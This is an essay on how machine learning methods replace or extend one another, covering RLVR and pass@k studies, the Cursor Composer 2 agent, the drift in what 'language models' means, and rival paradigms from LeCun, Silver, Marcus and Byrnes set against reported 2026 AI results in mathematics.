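Of the methods in this history, hand-designed image features such as SIFT lost most clearly, at least for recognising objects. They needed no training data, and a person could say what each number measured. But the networks that replaced them solved the same problems better, so the disappearance of these features is hard to count as a Kuhn-loss, the loss of an ability to solve a problem.

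In moving from support vector machines to deep networks, the field arguably lost the guarantees of convex optimisation. A support vector machine minimises an error that is convex in its weights, so any sound training procedure reaches the lowest possible value, wherever it starts. Two laboratories with the same data and settings should get the same classifier. Deep networks that start from different random weights end up different, and in practice nobody can prove that training has found the best one.

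Researchers had made a similar trade before. Rosenblatt's rule was certain to find a solution if one existed, but backpropagation was not. Olazaran reports that Rumelhart and colleagues conceded this in 1986 and replied that the method had worked well in all their tests. Both times, researchers gave up the certainty of solving an easier problem for a good chance of solving a harder one. The guarantees were also narrower than they may sound. Convexity ensures the best fit to the training data for a given set of features, but it can't make up for features that leave out relevant information.

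The loss of explanations, which Dhar concedes, was more serious. A doctor could ask an expert system which rules had led to a diagnosis, but nobody can yet get an equally reliable answer from a large network. However, expert systems could handle, and so explain, only a limited range of cases, so the loss is smaller than this comparison suggests.

Some research was also never done. Minsky said in 1981 that *Perceptrons* had been "too good" and that ten years had gone by without another significant paper on the subject. It is uncertain how much this delayed deep learning. If Hinton is right that the computers of the 1980s were far too slow and the labelled data sets far too small, an earlier start would have produced better theory and training methods but probably would not have led to AlexNet any sooner.

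### What "replaced" usually means

When people say one method replaced another, they often mean that it did so for one task, at one scale and for a time. Neural networks lost to support vector machines for roughly a decade. Tree-based methods lost in vision and speech long before anything beat them on tabular data. LSTMs lost to transformers by a margin that grows with compute, but researchers returned to the central idea of LSTMs when attention needed a lot of computation for long texts.

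We can't estimate from these cases how often displaced methods come back, because people remember the ones that did. Phrase tables in translation and Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition have had no comparable revival. The methods that did return had usually changed a lot. Perceptrons gained extra layers and a new training rule, recurrent layers lost the step that had made them slow, and logic came to be used for checking proofs rather than finding them.

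The surviving methods also stayed in use while they were out of favour. Researchers interested in the brain kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, and convolutional networks read cheques in the 1990s. Control engineers used state-space models for decades before they appeared in language models, and proof checkers had users in mathematics and software verification. A method that still has users in another field keeps its tools and some of its experts, which probably makes a later return much easier.

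## Whether changes since the transformer have been additions

Unlike the methods that disappeared and came back, the transformer has stayed in use since 2017, and developers have added training stages to it: pretraining, instruction tuning, RLHF, RLVR and practice with tools. Some of these additions made established lines of work obsolete. Researchers still argue about whether RLVR, which accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, adds any ability or only draws out abilities the model had already gained in pretraining.

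### The training stages

In pretraining, a network learns to predict text. Language models had long done this as one component of larger systems such as speech recognisers. Raffel (2023) explains in *A New Alchemy* that the component could become the whole system because almost any task with text, from summarising an article to writing a program, amounts to predicting a response to a request. A good enough predictor can therefore attempt all of them.

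By Raffel's account, this made much existing work less relevant. Translation, summarisation and other language tasks had each needed custom methods, but now one method worked reasonably well for most of them. Designing new architectures and new procedures for adjusting the weights also mattered less. At first, developers still fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained model for each task. Later models could often do a task when given a written request and a few examples. Raffel thinks prompting models this way wastes computation, and helped write a paper arguing that specialised models perform better and use less of it. If so, task-specific models fell out of favour partly because of fashion.

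A pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains the same network, with the same prediction objective, on requests paired with good answers. Users then no longer have to phrase a request as the opening of a document.

RLHF uses comparisons, because people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and learns scores that fit the formula

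probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 88%. This stage still uses the instruction-tuned model as the reference point for the penalty on drifting. RLHF made little obsolete. According to the news site Transformer, it mostly pushed models to express what they already knew in an agreeable way.

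RLVR grew out of RLHF, as *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) recounts. Besides exchanging the reward model for an automatic check, many developers replaced the learning rule. PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF, trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. A newer algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

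If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all match the average, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Reward models are still useful for tasks that a program can't check. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) notes that rule-based rewards don't extend well to complex tasks.

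An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing its next action. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built one for programming. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and continued pretraining it, mostly on code. It then gave the model a short round of supervised training, followed by reinforcement learning on software tasks with the same tools that Cursor's users have. The model could edit files, run commands and search the web.

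Cursor also tested how much the last stage, reinforcement learning, depends on the earlier ones. It gave three versions of a smaller model different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code beforehand, the more reward it earned afterwards, so reinforcement learning builds on pretraining and does not make up for a lack of it. It did replace the separate step that summarises the work when a task outgrows the amount of text the model can handle at once. Cursor trained the model to write that summary itself and continue from it, along with its other skills, and this led to fewer errors than the separate step.

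### What pass@k measures

To find out whether RLVR creates ability, researchers compare a model before and after training and allow each version many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k shows how many problems the model can solve at all. Here is an invented test with two problems:

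| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate, but it no longer solves problem B. If RLVR only draws out existing ability, the base model (the version before RLVR) should catch up as k grows, whereas if RLVR creates ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails no matter how many times it tries.

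### The experiments of 2025

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on new mathematics problems from the collection used for training.

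| Steps of RLVR | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 when given many attempts. A version trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, improved results at every number of attempts tested.

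One objection is that a model can guess a numerical answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also correct, and by that measure RLVR helped at every k. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test. They also read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard arithmetic problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

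The best evidence that RLVR can create ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They adapted puzzles from Manufactoria, a computer game about sorting robots, into a programming language they invented, so no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. Qwen3-4B solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. After training on 742 similar puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

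Ordinary RLVR failed here, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After about 100 steps, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for roughly 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

"Drawing out" is a strained description of training that takes a model from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding, even if 12,800 failures don't prove the base model's chance was exactly zero. A sceptic could make a stronger objection, that partial credit supplied information that standard RLVR lacks. In a separate set of tasks, on simulating bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder cases and new combinations of skills but did badly when a problem needed an unfamiliar kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics.

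### The results of 2026

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) questioned whether the base models had overtaken the trained ones. Yang retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and only narrowly.

The limit on answer length distorted the comparison. One base model hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. Yang then used a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 competition problems, excluding any that overlapped with one of the models' training data. Two trained models with 1.5 billion weights did fall behind their base model, somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, but two with 7 billion weights did not clearly fall behind within 128 attempts.

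In the smaller models, the losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, one trained version solved the first 105 times and never solved the second. On problems it no longer solved, the trained model usually kept giving the same wrong answer. RLVR can therefore reinforce a common mistake while improving most other answers.

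Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. Long training made these losses worse. On two mathematics tests, 15 further passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

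The choice of training problems matters as well. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on easy problems, hard ones or all of them. These are its pass@128 scores on three mathematics tests:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
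| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

The gains from hard problems are small. With longer training, the model solved more of the problems that the base model had failed to solve, but it forgot easier ones. Nguyen and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. A model has little to forget on unfamiliar puzzles, so its gains are visible, whereas in mathematics the losses can hide them.

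Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had Qwen3-8B write small programs that transform grids. After supervised training on one-step programs alone, reinforcement learning taught it almost nothing about two-step ones. With 100 two-step examples in the supervised training, the model solved 20.4% of two-step tasks within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning added 2.1 percentage points, but this gain disappeared by 512 attempts. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result more favorable to reinforcement learning, on chains of algebra problems. The model also needed some worked examples of chaining, but reinforcement learning then extended the skill to longer chains.

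Nearly all these models are small by current standards. Cursor's model has about a trillion weights, and both its average score and its best score over several attempts rose throughout reinforcement learning. Cursor was reporting on its own product, but the result suggests that the narrowing in small models may not occur in large agents with varied tasks.

On this evidence, RLVR mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. It can teach something new if the model has a way to reach its first success, such as partial credit or worked examples. Either way, RLVR depends on the model it starts from. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out that it would be unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2. Both sides of the dispute can therefore regard RLVR as an addition to pretraining, though they disagree about how much it adds.

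### The Ship of Theseus

Even if each stage builds on the one before, today's language models may not simply be better versions of those from 2020. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) examined what researchers meant by the term, searching 7,650 papers from ten leading conferences on language processing. The share that mentioned language models rose from 35% at ACL 2020 to 84% at EMNLP 2023.

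Over the same period, the term came to refer to different models. In 2020 it usually meant BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that researchers typically fine-tuned for each task. By 2023, GPT models had overtaken BERT. The table shows each family's share of all mentions of specific models.

| Family | EMNLP 2020 | EMNLP 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and models based on it | 55% | 25% |
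| GPT | 5% | 30% |
| Recurrent networks | 20% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 6% | 1% |

The mix of models at one conference usually overlapped by 71% to 86% with the mix at the next. The overlap with the mix three years later was only 24% to 31%.

Zhu and Rzeszotarski compare the term "language models" to the Ship of Theseus. In Plutarch's story, the Athenians replaced the ship's planks as they decayed, and philosophers argued about whether it was still the same ship. A name can likewise stay the same while everything it refers to changes. This matters in practice because about 80% of the papers mentioned one family of models more than all the others combined. A 2020 finding about "language models" may really be about BERT, and researchers should recheck it before applying it to a chatbot.

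A lasting name is therefore poor evidence of continuity. Gradual change doesn't guarantee continuity either, since speech recognisers lost nearly all their old parts through steps that each left most of the system in place. But this study counts mentions of individual models, and BERT and GPT are both transformers. If we group the mentions by design instead, the share for recurrent and convolutional networks fell from 26% to 3%, so the field was settling on the transformer even as it replaced individual transformer models.

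The turnover was also uneven. In the quarter of papers that mentioned language models least, the BERT family still accounted for over 40% of mentions in 2023. Researchers who only used language models as tools had much less reason to switch. The study counts words in papers, though, and ends before RLVR, so it can't show how far the term has shifted since.

### How much of the 2017 design remains

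The original transformer was a translation system with two halves, one that processed the source sentence and one that generated the translation. GPT models keep only the half that generates text. Developers have since replaced smaller components, such as the method of encoding word order, for modest savings in compute.

Companies disclose little about the design of their strongest closed models, so open-weight models are better evidence of what has changed since the 2017 transformer. Kimi K2.5, the basis of Cursor's agent, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights, but it uses only 32 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. In the 2017 design, every token passed through the same full set of layers. To generate text faster, Cursor also added layers that predict several tokens ahead, and the main model then checks those predictions together.

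Some models depart further from the 2017 design, whose main attraction was that attention made recurrence unnecessary. Most layers in hybrids such as Qwen3-Next and some Granite 4.0 models are recurrent. Attention still does its original job in these models, but the recurrent layers now share it. Closed models may have changed more than open ones. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the 2017 design, to study new architectures.

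### The three tests applied

The three tests from the opening section give different answers for different stages.

| Change | Old part still runs? | Skills keep their value? | Same problems and measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretrained model instead of a system for each task | The transformer does; task-specific designs mostly don't | Much less for designers of those systems | No |
| Instruction tuning | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
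| RLHF | Yes | Yes | No, human preference becomes a measure |
| RLVR | All except the reward model | Yes, except for builders of reward models for checkable tasks | No, automatic checks replace preference |
| Agents with tools | Yes | Yes | No, the measure is a finished piece of work |

The case for addition is strongest when judged by whether the old parts still run. Nguyen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) barely changes a model's neural tangent kernel, which describes how learning from one example affects the answers to others. A linear approximation around the base model closely reproduced the behaviour of the RLVR-trained models, but it failed badly for models given further supervised training. The models differed in their data as well as their training method, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. Still, RLVR evidently preserves most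 of the base model.

Changes since the transformer have had mixed effects on the value of specialists' skills. In 2023 Raffel described the architecture, the learning procedure and the training objective as basically fixed, which left specialists in those areas with less to do. Researchers soon returned to the objective with RLVR, and to architecture with hybrid models. Specialists in reinforcement learning gained the most, as their approach had seemed to lose out to the transformer but became a standard part of training transformers.

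Measures of success changed the most. Cursor judges its agent partly on a test built from its own engineers' work, because it found that public tests often failed to reflect what programmers need. The typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and comes with a much shorter description. Dotan and Milli would expect a new approach to bring its own standard like this. The test is sensible for a programming agent, but the typical language model of 2020 could not have attempted it.

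## Whether the next step will replace or extend large language models

Since 2017, developers have mostly built on the transformer. Several well-known researchers think the next big advance will mean dropping something central to today's models, but they disagree about what to drop.

| Who | What would go | What would stay |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Predicting text as the basis of intelligence | Deep networks, backpropagation, learning from unlabelled data |
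| David Silver and Rich Sutton | Imitating human data | Neural networks and reinforcement learning |
| Gary Marcus and neurosymbolic researchers | Relying on neural networks alone | Neural networks, joined to explicit symbols |
| Steven Byrnes | The whole class of algorithm | Little beyond the general idea of learning from experience |

Only Byrnes expects an entirely different kind of learning algorithm, and he hopes nobody finds it before there is a much better plan for making it safe. LeCun and Silver would each replace a large component, LeCun the training target and Silver the source of data. Neurosymbolic researchers would mostly add to what exists.

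### LeCun: world models instead of text prediction

LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 and started AMI Labs in Paris. *From language models to world models*, by the French data-protection authority CNIL, quotes an interview in which he told Le Monde that he wanted to begin "the third revolution in AI", after deep learning and chatbots. This would be AI that understands the physical world. LeCun thinks it needs a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to an agent's actions.

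A language model predicts its data in full detail. This works for text because the vocabulary is limited, so the model can assign a probability to every possible next token. Video is much harder to predict this way because nobody can predict details such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a model trained to do so wastes most of its capacity on them.

LeCun's alternative is JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture, which predicts a summary of what will happen. One network, the encoder E, turns an observation into a list of numbers. A second network, P, uses that list and the agent's action to predict the list for the next observation. In simplified form, training reduces the error

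‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is the present observation, a is the action and y is what follows. Nothing in this formula requires the encoder to keep track of the leaves.

The formula has a useless solution in which the encoder produces the same numbers for every input. The prediction is then always right and the error is zero, but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to compute the target E(y) with a separate, slowly changing copy of the encoder. Another is to add a term to the error that penalises encoders whose outputs carry too little information. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* calls these systems "notoriously fragile" to build, and suggests that LeWorldModel, a recent paper from LeCun's team, might change that.

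A world model would be only half of the system LeCun has in mind. *Transformer* describes a second part that acts, learns from the consequences and uses the world model to test actions before choosing one. In principle, it could also plan office work by breaking a goal such as "launch in a new market" into progressively smaller steps.

If LeCun is right, text prediction would lose its central role, but much of the current approach would stay in place. Meta's V-JEPA models, which he worked on, use vision transformers as encoders and learn by backpropagation, so the transformer may well survive.

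### Silver and Sutton: experience instead of human data

David Silver, a former doctoral student of Sutton's, led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026. Transformer reports that in April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) from trial and error alone. Silver wrote that language models would do well without him. Sutton is more critical of them and denies that imitating people is even a good starting point.

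Learning from experience needs a way to judge an action before its final result is known. Temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s, does this by comparing successive predictions:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the reward the agent expects from situation s onwards, r is the reward it just received, and s′ is the situation it has now reached. The number γ gives later rewards less weight, and α sets the size of the correction. If s′ looks better than expected, the estimate for s rises at once. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system seems to learn similarly.

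Silver's precedent for this is AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi without learning from human games. But AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game and a clear result at the end. Most real-world situations have neither, and it is often hard to tell which of many actions led to the reward. AlphaZero's chess skills also don't carry over to other tasks, though Silver is betting that its method of learning will.

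Today's language models already learn a good deal by trial and error during RLVR, but this refines a model that has first absorbed human knowledge through pretraining. Silver instead wants reinforcement learning to produce the knowledge.

### Marcus and the neurosymbolic researchers

Gary Marcus has argued since long before ChatGPT that neural networks generalise unreliably and need to be combined with explicit symbols, such as variables and rules that work the same way for any value. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs, who wants to give language models a symbolic system for inventing concepts, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, and that more data and weights make it denser but always leave holes. Cao argues that people get past the limits of what they know by revising a graph of concepts, and that they arrived at ideas such as number and entropy this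 way, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed after training.

Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon, offers a milder version in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). He says companies are interested in mathematics because they see general intelligence as a combination of machine learning's insights and mathematical precision. Few people who expect language models to keep improving would object to that view.

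### Byrnes's argument from the human cortex

Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, studies the safety of AI that works like the brain. His essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues from five premises that such AI will be a new paradigm, far more powerful than language models.

1. People can carry out projects that AI can't manage alone, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year. Some algorithm can therefore do these things.
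2. That algorithm is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks it starts out random and learns almost everything. Even if he is wrong about the cortex, the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.
3. The algorithm is general. One brain design, without modification, invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with survival on the savannah.
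4. Nobody has discovered how it works. There are dozens of theories of what the cortex's layers do, and they disagree. A correct and complete theory could run as a program with human abilities, but existing simulations are toys.
5. Language models do not contain this algorithm. More data, reinforcement learning and supporting software will not give them what they lack.

The first and fourth premises are hard to dispute. The genome supports the second less strongly than it seems to. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or some 750 megabytes. Only part of that concerns the brain, but even that part is much longer than the code that trains a language model, so the brain's design could still be quite complicated. One reader of the essay added that evolution works by small improvements, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of many useful tricks. Another replied that people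 copying those tricks one by one might get nothing useful until they had copied them all, just as a half-copied steam engine doesn't run.

The third premise leaves out culture. No individual invented rockets from scratch, and people, like language models, get most of their knowledge from earlier generations. Byrnes's best answer is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created together without having grown up with a grammatical language. A language model trained without any grammatical text would not start writing grammatically, so human learning evidently involves more than copying.

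The argument then depends on the fifth premise, which the other four do not imply. *Foom & Doom 1* asserts this premise without defending it. The brain shows that one algorithm can do these things, but it doesn't rule out that another could too.

### Can a language model learn a new subject?

Byrnes defends part of that premise in the discussion of another of his posts, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Continual learning means continuing to learn after training, as people do on the job. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so anything new has to come from its context window, the text it can take in at once.

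Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which a model's training data excludes linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything derived from it. The model then gets several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and must produce results that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

He reasons that the concepts depend on one another. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Each layer of a transformer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many such steps the model can take while computing one token. He thinks written notes don't help, because the model interprets them with the same unchanged weights it uses to read the textbooks. A student's brain, by contrast, changes over weeks of study, so that a page she couldn't follow at first starts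 to make sense.

Other participants replied that each token the model writes feeds the result of its last layer back into its first. A model that writes at length can therefore reason in many more steps than it has layers. It also stores intermediate calculations from earlier text, which might partly substitute for changes to its weights. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations it can use well. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations and more text of the same kind won't help.

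Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it, so the disagreement is about what the design allows and what training would produce. Writing does seem to remove the strict limit on the number of steps, as the replies argue. But Byrnes may still be right that training rarely teaches models to use this to build up a new subject.

Developers could also change the weights. In February 2026 Sakana AI described a method in which one network reads a document and produces a small set of weight changes for another. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. He allows that such a system might exist for language models, but says the learning would come from the added procedure, not from imitation. This is a large concession on whether language models will be replaced or extended, because a language model with an added learning procedure would be an extension.

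### The case for extension

The simplest argument that the next step will extend large language models is that scaling still works. Transformer reports little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, and says most leading researchers expect more data and compute to keep improving models in the near future. Byrnes can accept this forecast. In a 2026 update to his *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he compares language models to chess engines, which get stronger with every version but never learn to do anything except play chess.

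Predicting text may also produce some of what LeCun wants. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The network developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. In a later experiment, transformers learned to give nearly perfect driving directions for New York, but the map implied by their internal activity contained impossible streets. A text predictor can therefore learn a world model, but correct answers don't guarantee that it has learned one.

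Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Such ideas could extend language models rather than replace them, so his estimate is not a 50% chance of replacement. Attention and reinforcement learning from human feedback were also big ideas, and developers added both to systems that kept most of their other parts. His estimate mainly shows that someone building language models at the largest scale takes the possibility of a gap seriously.

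Continual learning is the gap people mention most. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a major bottleneck in June 2025, and that Ilya Sutskever later agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that laboratories were paying for practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel, and argued that most of this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do.

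Critics of Byrnes's essay argued that a brain-like method would not have to replace language models, because an early, weak version would probably be most useful in combination with them, and because almost any method can mix imitation with reinforcement learning. On their account, the new method would start as a component and improve over several years. Byrnes doubts that the mixture would work. He imagines installing a module in a person's brain that makes her repeat whatever she hears others say in the same situation, and he thinks it would interfere with her understanding.

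Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the future paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. But AlphaGo combined the older programs' tree search with networks that first learned from human games, so the comparison fits the critics' view better than his.

Sutskever stands between the two camps. He divides recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, and says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He agrees with LeCun and Silver that further scaling will not be enough. He expects researchers to use the hardware built for scaling, but his slogan leaves open whether they will discard the language model or add to it.

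### Mathematics and software in 2026

Language models did better in 2026 than even many optimists expected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists the main results in mathematics. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

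On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

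These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only recombine familiar material, but weaker evidence against the specific proposals for what should come next. LeCun's complaint is mainly about the physical world, and proving a theorem doesn't test a model's understanding of that. Neurosymbolic researchers can point out that a logical proof checker made the result credible, although it didn't find the argument. Silver and Sutton can say that mathematics is one of the few subjects where a model can learn by trial and error with perfectly reliable feedback. But the models that did this were first trained on human text, which Sutton considers the wrong place to start.

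VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

Software work comes closer to the weakness that Byrnes describes. In the continual learning discussion, he said it was widely agreed that language models become more likely to fail as they get further into unusual private codebases, whose many connected details appear nowhere on the internet. As of late 2026, coding agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The summaries that Cursor's agent writes for itself on long jobs suggest that notes help a model whose weights stay fixed. But agents are still less dependable on tasks with many steps. Learning a new codebase is also an easier test than learning linear algebra from scratch would be, because the model already knows the general concepts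 of programming.

### What the Riemann proof means for Byrnes's thesis

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes answers the objection that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it already. He argues that some discoveries are hard to make, even if they look simple afterwards, and gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame.

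The proof does not refute this argument. Byrnes never predicted that language models would fail to prove the hypothesis. The prize still went unclaimed for 26 years, which shows that a discovery can take a long time even when the reward is large.

The proof does count against Byrnes's related expectation that language models would help find the next paradigm only as useful tools, like programming libraries and preprint servers, and not as researchers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier setting and steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, which a programming library could not do. Claude still needed direction, though. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*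 reports that when a team at Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to attempt the problem, it soon stopped working on it and turned to a related question.

It matters more whether Claude invented a new concept, because Byrnes holds that language models are bad at inventing and using concepts absent from their training data. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because solving it should take a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two existing kinds. Nobody can yet say which of these the proof contains, or how much of it came from Claude. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

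Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival proof without AI, a 900-page draft that became public a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, people could solve the problem without AI in 2026, and Alpöge's proof is somewhat weaker evidence that AI has abilities people lack.

On 4 December 2026, two weeks after the proof, Byrnes (2026) repeated in *My AGI safety research* that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful, in a passage he marked as copied from the previous year with minor updates. Some sceptics have plainly been changing their tests. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a colleague who said within a week of the proof that AI lacks real creativity because it has never posed a question as good as Riemann's. It would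 be unfair to accuse Byrnes of this, since he had already named the billion-dollar company and the linear algebra experiment as things language models could not manage. The proof doesn't show whether they can manage either. As Williams notes, the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming.

A different weakness of Byrnes's prediction is that a lack of visible progress can't count against it, because he expects the new paradigm to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. Evidence against the prediction could still come from language models succeeding at the tasks he named, since that would undermine the fifth premise.

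### What the rival laboratories have shown

The alternatives have achieved much less so far, but some are already useful. Companies use world models to generate images and train self-driving cars. A robot running V-JEPA 2 has moved objects on command without having seen those particular objects before, a modest success for LeCun's approach.

General-purpose world models are at an earlier stage. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a realistic scene that an AI agent can explore. According to Transformer, the scene lasts only a few minutes, and the agent can do little more than walk around and jump. World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, has said that both Genie 3 and its own video model show what a viewer would see rather than what is actually there. Oliver Cameron, who runs the start-up Odyssey, says current world models are at about the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

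Genie 3 generates pixels, which LeCun's JEPA was designed to avoid doing, so progress with Genie 3 would do little to vindicate him. World models also seem to need scaling as much as language models did. Useful data, such as first-person video of everyday tasks, is scarce enough that start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

Silver's company has no product and probably won't have one for some time, and AMI Labs raised over $1 billion with no plans for revenue. The funding shows that investors take the ideas seriously, but it isn't evidence that the ideas work. It is too early to hold the lack of results against either company. Neural networks also looked weak shortly before 2012, though so did many methods that never became important.

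For now, the results of 2026 suggest that the next step will extend large language models rather than replace them. Language models have exceeded forecasts at difficult intellectual work, and no rival approach has matched them on comparably general tasks. But there is least evidence about the abilities that critics consider most important, learning efficiently from experience and coping with the physical world.

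### Alignment without human text

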